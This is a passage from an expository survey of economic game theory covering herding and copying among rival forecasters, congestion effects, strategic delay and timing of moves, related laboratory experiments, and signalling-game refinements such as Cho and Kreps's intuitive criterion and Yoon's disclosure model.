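With φ = 1.5, a lone reward of 3 has the same effect on a follower as a congestion cost of 0.23, and a lone reward of 6 has the same effect as a congestion cost of 0.47. If φ is larger than γ, k is negative, and the follower behaves like someone who wants to conform.

The two models differ when the evidence is very strong. In the prediction game, the cutoff is always below 1, so a follower who is nearly certain that its rival is right should copy it however large γ is. In a congestion model, crowding can outweigh even certainty. In an example from *Congested Observational Learning* (Eyster, Galeotti and colleagues, 2014), each earlier customer makes a restaurant less attractive, and diners will choose one they know to be worse if its queue is ten people shorter. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that people still imitate when congestion is modest, because the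 information in earlier choices outweighs the disadvantage of joining them.

People respond to payoffs that depend on others' choices, though the size of the effect varies across experiments. Eyster and colleagues describe an internet experiment by Drehmann and colleagues (2007), in which congestion costs only modestly shortened runs of identical choices, and a laboratory experiment by Owens (2010), in which participants responded strongly to both rewards and penalties for matching others.

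### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

If the reward and penalty are equal, A needs to know only that B's survey is better. If they differ, a small error in A's estimate of B's precision can reverse A's best response. For example, with φ = 1.5 and γ = 6, when A's survey conflicts with B's prediction, A should contradict B if B's precision is 0.80 but copy B if it is 0.81.

But A does not need to know B's precision for certain. The average is enough, as with the survey that fails one year in four. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (Lukyanov, 2025) uses such an average for forecasters who do not know whether a colleague has high or low ability. In Yoon's 2008 model, the follower does not know the leader's precision, but its average is 0.75. A follower with no signal should then copy if γ is below 3φ + 2, unless the leader's decision to go first gives information about its precision.

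**Independent errors.** Correlation between the surveys never makes A's more reliable than B's when they conflict, but it can move r anywhere from 2/3, if the agencies never make the same mistake, to 1. With φ = 1.5 and any γ below 4, A should copy B throughout this range. At γ = 6, A should contradict B if the errors are independent (r = 0.73), but copy B if A's survey is just a noisy copy of B's (r = 0.80). Contradicting a rival is therefore less attractive for a forecaster who uses much of the same data.

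**Risk neutrality.** The cutoff treats the payoffs as utilities. If they are sums of money and the player dislikes risk, the utilities of the four outcomes, written u, have to replace them, and the follower copies when

odds that the rival is right > [u(γ) − u(−1)] / [u(1) − u(−φ)]

Suppose A feels every loss twice as strongly as an equal gain. With φ = 1.5 and γ = 6, the right side falls from 2.8 to (6 + 2)/(1 + 3) = 2. The odds that B is right in a conflict are 8/3, so A now copies B. Risk aversion pushes a follower towards copying because the worst outcome, being wrong alone, can happen only to a player who disagrees with its rival. This is true even when γ and φ are equal, but A's behaviour doesn't change in that case because A already copies B. B would start to copy A only if the drop from 1 to −φ mattered to it more than 8/3 times as much as the rise from −1 to γ.

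A has less reason to copy B when B may be dishonest, and a larger reward for being the only correct predictor raises the confidence in B's honesty that A needs. If B might reverse its signal, A should copy B when their signals conflict only if the probability that B is truthful exceeds a threshold. That threshold is still 2/3 when γ = φ, but it rises to 0.84 when φ = 1.5 and γ = 3.

Within these games A has good reason to trust B. Let μ (mu) be the chance that a follower with no signal copies the leader. Yoon's 2008 paper shows that a leader with precision p gains

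(2p − 1)[2μ + (1 − μ)(γ + φ)]

by predicting what its signal suggests instead of the reverse. This is positive for every μ, so lying never pays, whether the leader expects the follower to copy it or to contradict it. The proof assumes that the leader has a signal of fixed quality and has to make a forecast. A leader with more options might use them, and Rasmusen and Yoon find that a player may deliberately make its own information coarser to deter imitation.

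### Efficient copying and wasteful copying

Yoon calls A's copying efficient because B has the better information and never ignores it. When the reward for being the only one right equals the penalty for being the only one wrong, the agencies' payoffs add up to 2 if both are right, 0 if one is, and −2 if neither is. Copying makes A as accurate as B, which raises this total from 0.8 to 1.2 on average.

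When A copies B, clients can't learn anything from A's survey. Suppose a client reads both forecasts and will build a factory only if the probability of H is at least 0.85. If both agencies reported their own surveys, two forecasts of H would put the probability at 0.86, and the client would build. If A always copies B, two forecasts of H mean only that B's survey read h, and the probability is 0.80, so the client would not build. A client who only wanted the best guess would lose nothing, because B's survey outweighs A's.

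The loss grows with the number of copiers. If twenty agencies with surveys like A's all copied B, the client would receive 21 identical forecasts that were right 80% of the time. A forecast that combined all 21 surveys would be right about 87% of the time. Each agency does best for itself by copying, but none takes into account the value of its own survey to others.

Smith, Sørensen and Tian (2021), in *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism*, work out how players should act to maximise everyone's utility over time, with later utility discounted. They find that players should still herd, but less than they do when they consider only themselves. An earlier version, Smith and Sørensen's *Informational Herding and Optimal Experimentation*, likewise finds that efficient herds arise for a smaller set of beliefs. Some copying is therefore worthwhile even when later players'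 utility counts, because at some point the benefit of one more signal is smaller than the harm from the mistakes needed to reveal it.

A lone reward can make forecasts more informative by discouraging copying. With φ = 1.5 and γ = 6, A follows its own survey, so its agreement with B is real evidence. A third forecaster, C, cares only about being right. Its survey has a precision of 0.83 and reads l, but A and B have both predicted H. If C knows that A always copies B, it should count only B's survey and follow its own, which outweighs B's. If C knows that A follows its own survey, the two forecasts together outweigh C's survey, and C should predict H. A's incentive to differ from B therefore makes C more likely to copy them both. Heinsalu describes this mechanism more generally, explaining that when players conform despite a wish to differ, their choices are stronger evidence, so later players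 have more reason to conform too.

With a stronger incentive to differ, A's forecast again carries no information about its survey. At γ = 15, A contradicts B whatever the survey shows. Eyster and colleagues find the same problem in long sequences, where congestion can make people alternate between two actions without revealing anything about their signals.

Copying can even add information when people see only some of the earlier choices. *Informative Imitation* (Antić and Pei, 2026) models people who decide in turn whether to adopt a risky product, each seeing only the last few choices. Some know whether the product is good, and some have such low costs that they adopt it regardless. The rest have high costs and don't know its quality, and they adopt only if everyone they can see has done so. Copying lengthens runs of adoption, so a run that someone sees is more likely to be part of a longer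 one, which on average contains more choices by people who knew the product was good.

Suppose that half the people know the quality, half have high costs, and each person sees the last two choices. By Antić and Pei's formula, two adoptions in a row multiply the odds that the product is good by 2.25 if uninformed high-cost people never copy, and by 2.5 if they always do. One person's copying can therefore make copying more worthwhile for the next, which can produce several equilibria. When it does, the one with the most copying is best for welfare. The effect disappears if each person sees only one earlier choice, because copying then raises the frequency of adoption by the same proportion whether the product is good or bad.

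## Should a predictor go first or wait?

If A and B can choose when to announce, both have a reason to wait. A wants to see B's forecast before making its own. B will follow its own survey whatever A says, but it wants to keep A from copying its forecast, because B gets extra credit if it alone is right.

Yoon found plenty of support for the first motive in business history. Microsoft released Internet Explorer after Netscape's browser and built on its rival's features, and a study by Golder and Tellis found that pioneers in new markets very often failed, while later entrants came to dominate. The evidence for the second motive is indirect, because Yoon knew of no study that tested it. Yoon relied instead on patent research, which found that innovation is concentrated in industries such as pharmaceuticals, where patents are easy to define and imitation is easy to detect. That fits the idea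 that firms hold back when rivals can copy them, but it is evidence about how much firms innovate and gives little indication of when they do so.

### Yoon's two-round game

In Yoon's 2007 model, each agency makes one forecast, in round 1 or round 2, and cannot revise it. Waiting until round 2 costs c, which Yoon interprets as a loss of reputation for being slow. An agency that waits sees its rival's forecast only if the rival made it in round 1. With the lone reward and lone penalty both equal to γ, and γ = 2 as before, the expected payoffs for each order of play are:

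| | B predicts in round 1 | B predicts in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A predicts in round 1** | A: 0, B: 0.8 | A: 0, B: 0.8 − c |
| **A predicts in round 2** | A: 0.6 − c, B: 0.6 | A: −c, B: 0.8 − c |

Leaving aside the cost, A gains 0.6 by waiting if B goes first and nothing if B also waits. B gains 0.2 by waiting if A waits and nothing if A goes first.

The earlier count of the years in which the surveys conflict works for any precisions and any γ. The chance that only B's survey is right exceeds the chance that only A's is right by pB − pA. When only B's is right, copying raises A's payoff by γ + 1 and lowers B's by γ − 1, and when only A's is right, these changes are reversed. A therefore gains (pB − pA)(γ + 1) on average from waiting, and B gains (pB − pA)(γ − 1) on average by preventing the copying.

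A's gain is always the larger of the two, so as the cost of delay rises, B stops waiting first. This produces three regimes in the example:

- If c is above 0.6, waiting costs more than either agency can gain, and both predict in round 1.
- If c is between 0.2 and 0.6, B predicts in round 1 because preventing A from copying is not worth the cost. A waits and copies.
- If c is below 0.2, there is no equilibrium in which each agency chooses its round with certainty.

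The third case has no such equilibrium. Suppose B is certain to wait. A would then see nothing in round 2, so it goes first to avoid losing c. But if A goes first, it can't copy B, so B also goes first to avoid losing c. A would then rather wait, which gives B a reason to wait as well, and the cycle starts again.

In the only equilibrium, both predictors randomize. A goes first with probability z, and B goes first with probability q. A is willing to randomize only if its expected gain from waiting equals the cost, so 0.6q = c. The corresponding condition for B is 0.2(1 − z) = c. At c = 0.1, q is 1/6 and z is 1/2.

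Each agency's probability of going first therefore depends on its *rival's* gain from waiting. If γ rises from 2 to 4, A gains more from waiting, yet it goes first with probability 5/6 instead of 1/2. B now loses more when A copies it, so B would certainly wait if A didn't go first more often.

This also casts doubt on one of Yoon's interpretations. If A's precision rises from 0.6 to 0.65, the probability that B goes first increases from 1/6 to 2/9. Yoon explains this by saying that B sometimes invites A to copy it as insurance against being wrong alone. But being copied still lowers B's payoff by 0.15 on average, so B has no reason to want it if it cares only about its expected payoff. A simpler explanation is that A now has less to learn from B, and would never wait unless B were more likely to go first.

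### Why a cost of delay can help

The following table shows the payoffs, net of the cost, at several costs. The last column gives the share of A's forecasts that are right.

| Cost c | Order of play | A | B | Total | A right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B waits, A learns nothing | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 60% |
| 0.1 | Both randomize | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 62% |
| 0.3 | B leads, A follows | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 80% |
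| 0.5 | B leads, A follows | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 80% |
| 0.7 | Both in round 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 60% |

If there is no penalty for waiting, B always waits and A never sees B's forecast. With a penalty of 0.1, B leads and A follows only one time in twelve, while both wait five times in twelve. A then does no better than if waiting were forbidden, and B does worse by 0.1. A penalty of 0.3 is high enough to make B go first. A's forecasts improve as a result, which adds more to the two agencies' combined payoff than A's penalty for waiting takes away.

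A higher cost of waiting is not always better, though. When A waits and copies B, the total is 1.2 − c, compared with 0.8 when both predict at once, so waiting benefits the pair only if c is below 0.4. But A keeps waiting until c reaches 0.6, because it ignores the 0.2 that B loses when A copies it. Without rivalry (γ = 1), B would have no reason to wait, and A would gain exactly 0.4 from waiting, before subtracting c, so A would wait only when this raised the pair's total.

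Rasmusen and Yoon study market entry, where delay also has a cost, and find that more accurate information can lead to inefficiency by increasing the incentive to delay. The same can happen here. Suppose c is 0.3 and B's precision rises from 0.8 to 0.95. B's gain from waiting is now 0.35, so B no longer always goes first. B's payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.95, but A's falls from 0.3 to −0.15, and the total falls from 0.9 to 0.8. The share of A's forecasts that are right drops from 80% to 69%, even though A has a better-informed rival to learn from.

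The outcome also depends on who is penalised for waiting. Yoon considers customers who notice only which firm moved second, and who penalise that firm. If both firms wait and then act together, neither is penalised. In this version, the two agencies always predict simultaneously, so A never gets to copy B. They predict in round 2 if the penalty is below 0.6 and in round 1 if it is above.

The race to go second also depends on A being willing to copy B's forecast. With a lone penalty of 1.5 and a lone reward of 6, each agency follows its own survey even after seeing the other's forecast. A then gains nothing by waiting, and B doesn't need to wait to keep A from copying it, so both predict in round 1 if waiting has any positive cost.

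### Learning from silence

In Yoon's game, A can learn nothing about the state from B's waiting, because B has the same reason to wait whether its signal is h or l. In other models, players with different signals wait for different lengths of time, so each can learn from how long the other has waited.

In *Endogenous Timing and the Clustering of Agents' Decisions*, Gul and Lundholm (1995) study two players who each know one of two numbers and try to predict their sum. The sum is the value of a project, and waiting reduces a player's payoff more when the project is more valuable. A player with a high number therefore expects to lose more by waiting and predicts early.

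Suppose each number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the players hold 0.8 and 0.3. If they had to predict simultaneously, each would estimate the other's number at 0.5, and they would predict 1.3 and 0.8. If they can choose when to predict, the player with 0.8 goes first. Because the other player hasn't yet predicted, the leader infers that the other number is below 0.8, estimates it at 0.4, and predicts 1.2. The follower can work out the leader's number from this prediction and predicts the exact sum, 1.1.

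The gap between the predictions has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1. Averaged over all pairs of numbers, it falls by half, from 1/3 to 1/6. The second player made full use of both numbers, and the first took the second's silence into account. Someone who saw only two similar predictions, one soon after the other, might still conclude that the second player had ignored its own information and copied the first.

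Information can be lost when players choose only whether to invest. In Chamley and Gale's *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (1994), a player's profit depends only on its own action and the state, so no player loses by being copied. Only some players have an opportunity to invest. Opportunities are more common when conditions are good, so having one is good news. A player with an opportunity may still wait to see how many others invest.

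In a two-firm example, each firm gets an opportunity to invest with probability 0.8 in state H and 0.2 in state L. Investing costs 0.7 and returns 1 in state H and nothing in state L. A firm with an opportunity assigns H a probability of 0.8 and expects a profit of 0.1 from investing immediately. Learning that the other firm also has an opportunity would raise the probability to 0.94 and the expected profit to 0.24, while learning that it has none would lower the probability to 0.5 and lead to an expected loss of 0.2.

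Suppose profits lose a tenth of their value if a firm waits one period. Waiting would be better if the other firm were sure to invest at once whenever it could, but investing immediately would be better if the other firm were sure to wait, since there would be nothing to learn. In the symmetric equilibrium, a firm with an opportunity invests at once with probability about 0.68. A firm that waits will follow if it sees the other invest. If it sees no investment, the probability it assigns to H falls to 0.68, just below the 0.70 it needs to break even, and it gives up.

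When both firms have opportunities, there is about a 10% chance that both wait and then abandon a project that their combined information strongly favours. Each firm's expected profit at the start is 0.1, the same as if neither could see the other. In general, according to Ohio State University's lecture notes on Chamley and Gale, strategic delay uses up everything the players could have gained by learning from each other. The same is true of agency A in Yoon's game when both agencies randomize.

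The length of a period also affects whether firms wait. If profits lost more than about 39% of their value in one period, both firms in the example would invest immediately. Chamley and Gale find that when periods are very short, the game ends quickly and investment may collapse. This risk disappears as periods become longer. Once there are enough players, adding more increases the number who wait but not the rate of investment. With very many players, low investment is followed by either a surge or a collapse.

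### Does the best-informed player go first?

In Chamley and Gale's model, all players with an opportunity to invest have equally good information. In Zhang's (1997) *Strategic Delay and the Onset of Investment Cascades*, signal quality varies, and each player knows only the quality of its own signal. As in Chamley and Gale's model, a player's action affects others only through the information it reveals. The best-informed player has the least to learn from others, so it is the first to decide that waiting longer isn't worthwhile. When it acts, the rest infer that its signal was better than theirs and copy it immediately, without revealing anything about their own signals. Cartwright's (2015) *Strategic delay and information cascades* corrects part of this result. Players still delay, but the others rush to copy the first only when the cost of investing is relatively extreme.

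Rivalry can reverse the order. Frisell (2003), in *On the Interplay of Informational Spillovers and Payoff Externalities*, considers two firms that each choose a product design and a time to enter a market. A firm's profit falls with delay and with the square of the distance between its design and the unknown best design. The profit also includes a term −α × (distance between the two firms' designs)², so the firms benefit from similar designs when α is positive and from different designs when it is negative.

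Suppose the better-informed firm's signal has an error variance of 0.5 and the other firm's has an error variance of 1. If α = 0, following instead of leading is worth 0.67 to the worse-informed firm and 0.17 to the better-informed one, before the cost of delay. If α = −0.37, it is worth 0.14 to the worse-informed firm and 0.40 to the better-informed one. The better-informed firm doesn't need much help finding the best design, but by going second it benefits from the chance that its rival has chosen a poor design far from its own.

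This reversal requires very strong rivalry. In Frisell's thesis, *Information and Politics* (2001), the switch occurs at an α of about −0.35, but the leader uses its private signal only if α is above about −0.38. The worst-informed firm therefore goes first only in the narrow range between these values. In Yoon's game, the reversal never happens in an equilibrium without randomization, because A's gain from waiting always exceeds B's by 2(pB − pA), or 0.4 in the example, however large γ is.

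### Waiting for someone else's result

In the models so far, a follower sees what the leader did before anyone knows whether it was right. Often people can also wait to see how the leader's choice turned out. Wagner (2018), in *Who goes first?*, gives the example of Werner Forssmann, a German doctor who in 1929 pushed a tube through a vein in his arm into his heart. Many people believed this would be fatal, but Forssmann survived, and other doctors learned that the procedure was safe without taking the same risk.

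In Wagner's model, once the first player invests, everyone learns whether the project is good. Suppose a good project returns 1, a bad one loses 1, and a player thinks the project has a 60% chance of being good. Investing first is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Letting someone else go first is worth 0.6 minus the cost of the delay, because the player can then invest only if the project is good.

If the players have information of fairly similar quality, they grow more pessimistic as time passes and nobody invests, and total investment is too low. If one player knows much less than the others, that player may end up taking the risk. A well-informed player with good news is strongly tempted to invest, and will wait only if a less-informed rival seems likely to invest soon. When a player is likely to invest soon but doesn't, others learn a lot from the delay. The better-informed player therefore learns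 more than its rival, which widens the gap between them. Eventually the poorly informed player invests if nobody else has, whether or not the project is good. This can lead to too much investment, and the poorly informed bear most of the cost.

Waiting can also give a large group accurate information when its members see only each other's choices. In *Social Learning with Endogenous Timing*, Hauser, Murto and Välimäki (2023) find two equilibria when many players guess the state and choose when to guess. In one, everyone immediately copies the first player to act, and the whole group may be wrong. In the other, players with the strongest signals act slowly, one after another, while the rest watch, and almost everyone eventually chooses correctly.

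Learning can be slow in the second equilibrium. Suppose the states are equally likely at first and players discount the future at 5% a year. Hauser and colleagues' formula implies that the group takes an average of one year to learn the state if the strongest signals have a precision of 0.8, and more than five years if they have a precision of 0.6. Players with weaker signals have more to gain from waiting, so they are willing to wait even when the group learns slowly.

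### Experiments on timing

Participants in Çelen and Hyndman's (2012) *An experiment of social learning with endogenous timing* delayed their decisions to learn from others. They played in pairs, and each player had three stages in which to choose between a safe action with a fixed payoff and a risky one. A player could switch from safe to risky but not back, so choosing safe first left time to see what the other player did.

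*The effect of endogenous timing on coordination under asymmetric information* (Brindisi, Çelen and Hyndman, 2014) studies two players who have private information about the economy and do better if both invest. A sufficiently confident player should invest immediately. The other player then has more reason to follow, because it has learned that the economy is probably strong and it no longer risks investing alone. In an earlier version of the paper, Brindisi and Hyndman (2011) found that the information affected participants' choices more than the removal of this risk did. Participants also did significantly better when they could choose their timing. *Learning and Strategic Delay in a Dynamic Coordination Game* (Qi, 2022), a theoretical study of coordination among many players, likewise finds that learning improves the outcome, while an option to delay without learning has no effect. Unlike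 B in Yoon's game, an investor in these settings wants others to copy it.

In *Can Communication Mitigate Strategic Delays in Investment Timing?*, Mermer, Onderstal and Sonnemans (2023) tested whether people wait for someone else to take a risk. Their 160 participants, recruited in Amsterdam, played repeatedly in groups of two and four. Each player chose a time to invest in a project, from 0 to 100, where 100 meant never investing. The project was equally likely to be good or bad. If it was good, everyone in the group received 100 points minus the earliest investment time. Only the earliest investor paid the cost, which was a quarter of that amount, and players who tied for first split it.

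Investing alone at time 0 gives a player an average of 25 points, while the others get 50 each. In the two-player equilibrium, each player picks a time at random, with every time equally likely, so the first investment comes at 33.3 on average. In groups of four, players rely more on one another, and the predicted delay rises to 42.9. Each player expects only 25 points in either case. If both members of a pair invested at time 0 and shared the cost, they would expect 37.5 each.

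In fact, groups of four invested sooner than pairs. Mermer and colleagues note that experiments on volunteering often find the same thing, perhaps because a larger group is more likely to include someone who is generous or makes a mistake. Letting participants chat before choosing cut the delay in the first period by about half for both group sizes. Over all periods, it cut the delay by 40% in pairs but had no significant effect in groups of four, where some players stayed out of the chat and let others invest. The participants had no private signals, so the experiment tests willingness to take a risk for others, not the ability to infer what others know.

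When players have to learn from others' investments, equilibrium theory predicts their behaviour only roughly. Levin, Peck and Ivanov (2012) found that participants in such a game reacted sensibly overall but departed substantially from equilibrium. Some departures looked like random error, while others were systematic and suggested that participants had missed subtle features of the game.

The option to wait can help even when there is nothing to learn about the state. In a game where two players do best if both take a risky action, Jin, Zhou and Brandenburger (2023) found that players reached efficient outcomes more often when they could delay, as they could signal their intentions by waiting. But both players may wait, so that neither leads. *Endogenous Price Leadership with Asymmetric Costs* (2019) reports an experiment in which two firms with different costs chose when to set their prices.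 The low-cost firm, the predicted leader, set its price in the first period more often than the high-cost firm. Between 40% and 57% of observations matched the equilibrium, depending on the treatment, but the most common outcome was that both firms waited.

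## What changes when the first predictor knows it is being read?

In Yoon's 2007 game, both agencies knew each other's precision, so A learned nothing new from B's decision to wait. If the leader's precision is private, the follower can learn from the leader's timing as well as its forecast. A leader who realises this will choose both with the follower's reaction in mind.

Economists call this a *signalling game*. The sender has private information (its type) and takes an action. The receiver sees the action, updates its beliefs about the sender's type, and replies. Both players' payoffs can depend on the type, the action and the reply, so the sender must work out what the receiver would believe after each action. In *Lecture 3* of an MIT course on game theory, Wolitzky (2024) gives the example of a business owner who, when selling shares, keeps a large stake to convince investors that the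 firm is valuable.

### Beliefs about actions nobody expects

The usual solution for these games is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, which has three requirements:

- Each type of sender takes the action that is best for it, given how the receiver will reply.
- After any action that some type takes, the receiver updates by Bayes' rule and gives its best reply.
- After an action that no type takes, the receiver's reply must still be the best one for some belief about the sender.

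The third requirement is weak because Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the action, which is zero here. The receiver may therefore believe almost anything after a surprising action. Theorists add some limits in games with more players. One is that players can't signal what they don't know, a condition that *Equilibrium Refinements* (Manea, 2016) attributes to Fudenberg and Tirole. So if players' types are independent, a surprising action by one player shouldn't change anyone's beliefs about another player's type.

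An equilibrium is *separating* if every type acts differently, so that the action reveals the type, and *pooling* if all types act alike, so that the receiver learns nothing. In the running example, a truthful B separates its two signals, and a B that always says H pools them. (In a *semi-separating* equilibrium, the action reveals only part of the sender's information.)

*Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987), by In-Koo Cho and David Kreps, studies beliefs about unexpected actions. In its best-known example, with the numbers used in the blog post *Cho and Kreps* (2013), a man is surly with probability 90% and a wimp with probability 10%. An opponent sees whether he has beer or quiche for breakfast, then decides whether to fight him. Surly men prefer beer and wimps prefer quiche. The man gets 1 point for having his preferred breakfast and 2 for avoiding a fight. The opponent gets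 1 point for fighting a wimp or leaving a surly man alone, and nothing otherwise.

In one equilibrium, both types have beer. The opponent learns nothing from this and leaves the man alone, but would fight a man who had quiche because he would think the man was probably a wimp. A surly man gets 3 points and a wimp gets 2, but a wimp who switched to quiche would get only 1.

In another equilibrium, both types have quiche because the opponent would take beer as a sign that a man is a wimp. A surly man gets 2 points and would get 1 by switching to beer. The opponent's belief seems perverse, but it doesn't violate Bayes' rule, since nobody has beer in this equilibrium.

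Cho and Kreps's *intuitive criterion* rules out this second equilibrium because it attributes an unexpected action only to types who could gain from it. A wimp already gets 3 points from quiche and could get at most 2 from beer, while a surly man could go from 2 points to 3 by switching to beer. The opponent should therefore conclude that a man drinking beer is surly and leave him alone. Surly men would then switch to beer, so the equilibrium breaks down. The equilibrium in which everyone has beer survives, because only a wimp could gain from switching to quiche.

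The economist Joseph Stiglitz objected that this reasoning stops too early, because it revises what the receiver infers from the unexpected action but not from the usual one. Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, illustrates the problem with a version of Spence's education game. Each worker's value to employers is either 1 or 2, and employers pay each worker the value they expect. Education adds nothing to that value, and each unit costs a low-value worker 1 and a high-value worker 0.5.

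Suppose a quarter of workers are low-value. If nobody gets any education, everyone earns 1.75. Suppose one worker then gets 0.4 units. A low-value worker would keep at most 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, which is less than 1.75, so under the intuitive criterion employers must conclude that this worker is high-value. A high-value worker would then earn 2 and keep 1.8 after paying for the education, so the pooling equilibrium fails. In the only outcome that satisfies the criterion, high-value workers get one full unit of education and keep 1.5, while low-value workers earn 1. Both types are worse off than when nobody got any education.

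But if all high-value workers got 0.4 units of education, employers would pay uneducated workers only 1. Low-value workers would then get 0.4 units too, which would bring the wage back down to 1.75. High-value workers would keep 1.55, less than they started with, so they had no reason to deviate. The same extra step doesn't change the result in the breakfast game. The wimps would switch to beer along with the surly men, but the opponent would still leave everyone alone because 90% of the men are surly.

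Cho and Kreps admitted that their criterion was "not completely intuitive". Zeng's alternative compares whole equilibria. In the education game, it selects pooling when at most half the workers are low-value, and separation otherwise.

Another approach, which Wolitzky attributes to Denti, assumes that the receiver must give up a little of its payoff to observe the sender's action. A receiver who is sure that nobody drinks beer wouldn't check for it, so the threat to fight beer drinkers disappears. Surly men then always have beer, as the intuitive criterion also predicts.

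### Yoon's disclosure game

Yoon's 2008 model has an informed forecaster, M, and an uninformed one, U. M's precision p is hidden and equally likely to be anywhere between ½ and 1. M can predict in round 1, so that U sees its forecast, or wait until round 2 without penalty. U has to predict in round 2. If M waits, U has no information, and M expects U to predict H or L with equal probability.

As shown earlier, a leader in this model never gains by predicting against its signal. The same is true if M waits, since U's guess then matches M's forecast half the time, just as if U copied it with probability one half. The only thing left for M to decide is whether to let U see its forecast. M's expected payoff is

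- 2p − 1 if U copies it
- γp − φ(1 − p) if U contradicts it
- the average of these two if M waits.

M should therefore predict early if U's reply will be better for M than a coin toss between copying and contradicting. M wants U to copy if

p < (φ − 1) / (γ + φ − 2)

and to contradict it if p is higher.

When the penalty for being wrong alone is larger (γ = 2 and φ = 4), M wants U to copy its forecast if M's precision p is below 3/4. U will copy any early forecast, because the earlier cutoff between copying and contradicting is only 3/8 at these payoffs. At p = 0.6, M's expected payoff is 0.2 if it predicts early and −0.1 if it waits. At p = 0.9, the payoffs are 0.8 and 1.1. M therefore predicts early only when p is below 3/4, to avoid being wrong alone.

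When U sees an early forecast, it can infer that M's precision is between 0.50 and 0.75, with an average of 0.625. It still copies, because it expects a payoff of 0.25 from copying and −1.75 from contradicting. Because M hides its better forecasts, U is right only 56% of the time overall, compared with 75% if M always went first.

If the reward and penalty are equal (γ = φ), M wants U to contradict it at every precision, but U would copy any early forecast. M therefore always waits. This result depends on having only two players. Yoon (2019), in *Strategic Information Disclosure to be imitated under Informational and Payoff Externality*, finds that with more players, one with middling information may reveal it even when γ = φ. The least-informed player then copies that player, who thus avoids being the only one penalised.

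When the lone reward γ is greater than φ, M again wants U to contradict it at every precision, but U may now be willing to do so. With γ = 4 and φ = 2, U should copy M if it thinks M's average precision is above 5/8 and contradict M if it thinks the average is below that. If M always predicted early, its average precision would be 3/4 and U would copy it, so M would rather wait.

Yoon finds an equilibrium in which M predicts early only if

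p < (3γ − φ + 2) / (2γ + 2φ + 4)

which is again 3/4 at these payoffs. The average precision of the early forecasts is then exactly 5/8, so U is indifferent, and it copies half the time.

The cutoff reaches 1 when γ = 3φ + 2. When γ is higher than that, M always predicts early and U always contradicts it in one equilibrium. With γ = 12 and φ = 2, for example, U would copy only if the average precision were above 0.8125, but it is 0.75. In a second equilibrium, M predicts early only when p is above (γ − φ)/(γ + φ + 2), which is 0.625 in this example, and U again copies half the time.

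Whenever γ is greater than φ, there is also an equilibrium in which M never reveals its forecast, because U would take an early prediction as a sign of high precision and copy it. The table below lists the equilibria, and its last column gives the result when precision is publicly known.

| Payoffs | When M predicts early | U's reply to an early forecast | When M predicts early if U knows p |
|---|---|---|---|
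| γ = 2, φ = 4 | p below 0.75 | Copy | p below 0.75 |
| γ = φ | Never | Copy | Never |
| γ = 4, φ = 2 | p below 0.75 | Copy half the time | p below 0.625 |
| γ = 4, φ = 2 | Never | Copy | p below 0.625 |
| γ = 12, φ = 2 | Always | Contradict | p below 0.8125 |
| γ = 12, φ = 2 | p above 0.625 | Copy half the time | p below 0.8125 |
| γ = 12, φ = 2 | Never | Copy | p below 0.8125 |

Yoon says that the intuitive criterion is difficult to apply here because M's precision can take any value in a range, while M has only two times to choose from. Even if it could be applied, it wouldn't remove the equilibria without disclosure. When γ is greater than φ, M would gain from predicting early if U contradicted it more than half the time, and lose if U copied it more than half the time. This is true at every precision, so no type of M has more reason than another to make an unexpected early forecast.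 The stricter D1 criterion, which grew out of Banks and Sobel's *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games* (1987), doesn't remove these equilibria either, because it rules out a type only if another type would gain from the same action under more of U's possible responses.

### Why hiding precision matters

If U knows M's precision and γ is greater than φ, M reveals only forecasts that U will contradict. M hides its forecast when its precision is above the copy-or-contradict cutoff, so a very precise M never predicts early.

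Suppose γ = 12, φ = 2 and M's precision is 0.9. If U knew that precision, it would copy an early forecast, so M would wait and expect 5.7. If U doesn't know it and M always predicts early, U assumes an average precision of 0.75 and contradicts M's forecast. M then expects 10.6, because U can't tell a very good forecast from an average one.

U can learn something about M's precision from M's decision to wait, but it can't use this knowledge because it still doesn't know whether M favours H or L. With γ = 2 and φ = 4, for example, waiting means only that p is above 3/4. Yoon contrasts this with a model by Mailath (1993), in which an informed firm chooses when to enter a market. Waiting would reveal that the market is profitable, so the firm goes first, even though it would earn more on average if both firms acted at the same time.

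### How firm are the cutoffs?

Yoon's results are firmer where M strictly prefers its equilibrium choice. When the lone penalty is larger, M strictly prefers to predict early below the cutoff and to wait above it. In the equilibrium where the lone reward is very large and M always predicts early, M strictly prefers predicting early at every precision.

When U copies half the time, however, M is indifferent between predicting early and waiting. With γ = 4 and φ = 2, M's expected payoff is 0.9 either way if its precision p is 0.6, and 2.1 if p is 0.9. M therefore has no reason to use 3/4 as its cutoff. It could just as well predict early only when p is between 0.55 and 0.70, since the average p in that range is also 5/8. Yoon gets a single cutoff by assuming that M's choice changes only once as p rises.

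Yoon explains the result by saying that an M with low precision reveals its forecast so that U will copy it. The payoffs don't support this. At a precision of 0.6, M would get 0.2 if U copied it and 1.6 if U contradicted it.

A small penalty for waiting can give M a reason to use the cutoff. With a penalty of 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which U copies 55% of the time and M strictly prefers to predict early whenever p is below 3/4. But if the penalty is for predicting early instead, only a more precise M would accept it. The average precision of early forecasts would then be at least 3/4, so U would copy them all, and M would stop predicting early.

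With γ = 12 and φ = 2, costs have the opposite effect. A small cost of predicting early supports the equilibrium in which M reveals only when p is above 0.625, and a small cost of waiting eliminates that equilibrium. *Strategic Disclosure Of Meaningful Information To Rival* (Yoon, 2017) returns to costly disclosure and finds that M may still reveal its signal if the reward and penalty differ.

The 2008 paper ranks the equilibria by expected payoff and, in the middle range, puts partial disclosure above no disclosure. With γ = 4 and φ = 2, the ranking is based on comparing U's payoff of 0.25 when M reveals its forecast with U's average of 0 when M never does. But under partial disclosure, M waits in half of all cases, and M's precision in those cases averages 0.875. U's expected payoff in them is −0.25, so its overall average is also 0. U gains nothing from seeing the forecast, because copying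 it half the time is no better than tossing a coin.

### When actions change what the rival sees

M makes one forecast, which can't affect the state. In *Forecasting and Manipulating the Forecasts of Others* (Babichenko, 2026), players act continuously and their actions change the state. Each player sees only a noisy private reading of the state, so each player's actions also change the evidence its rival receives.

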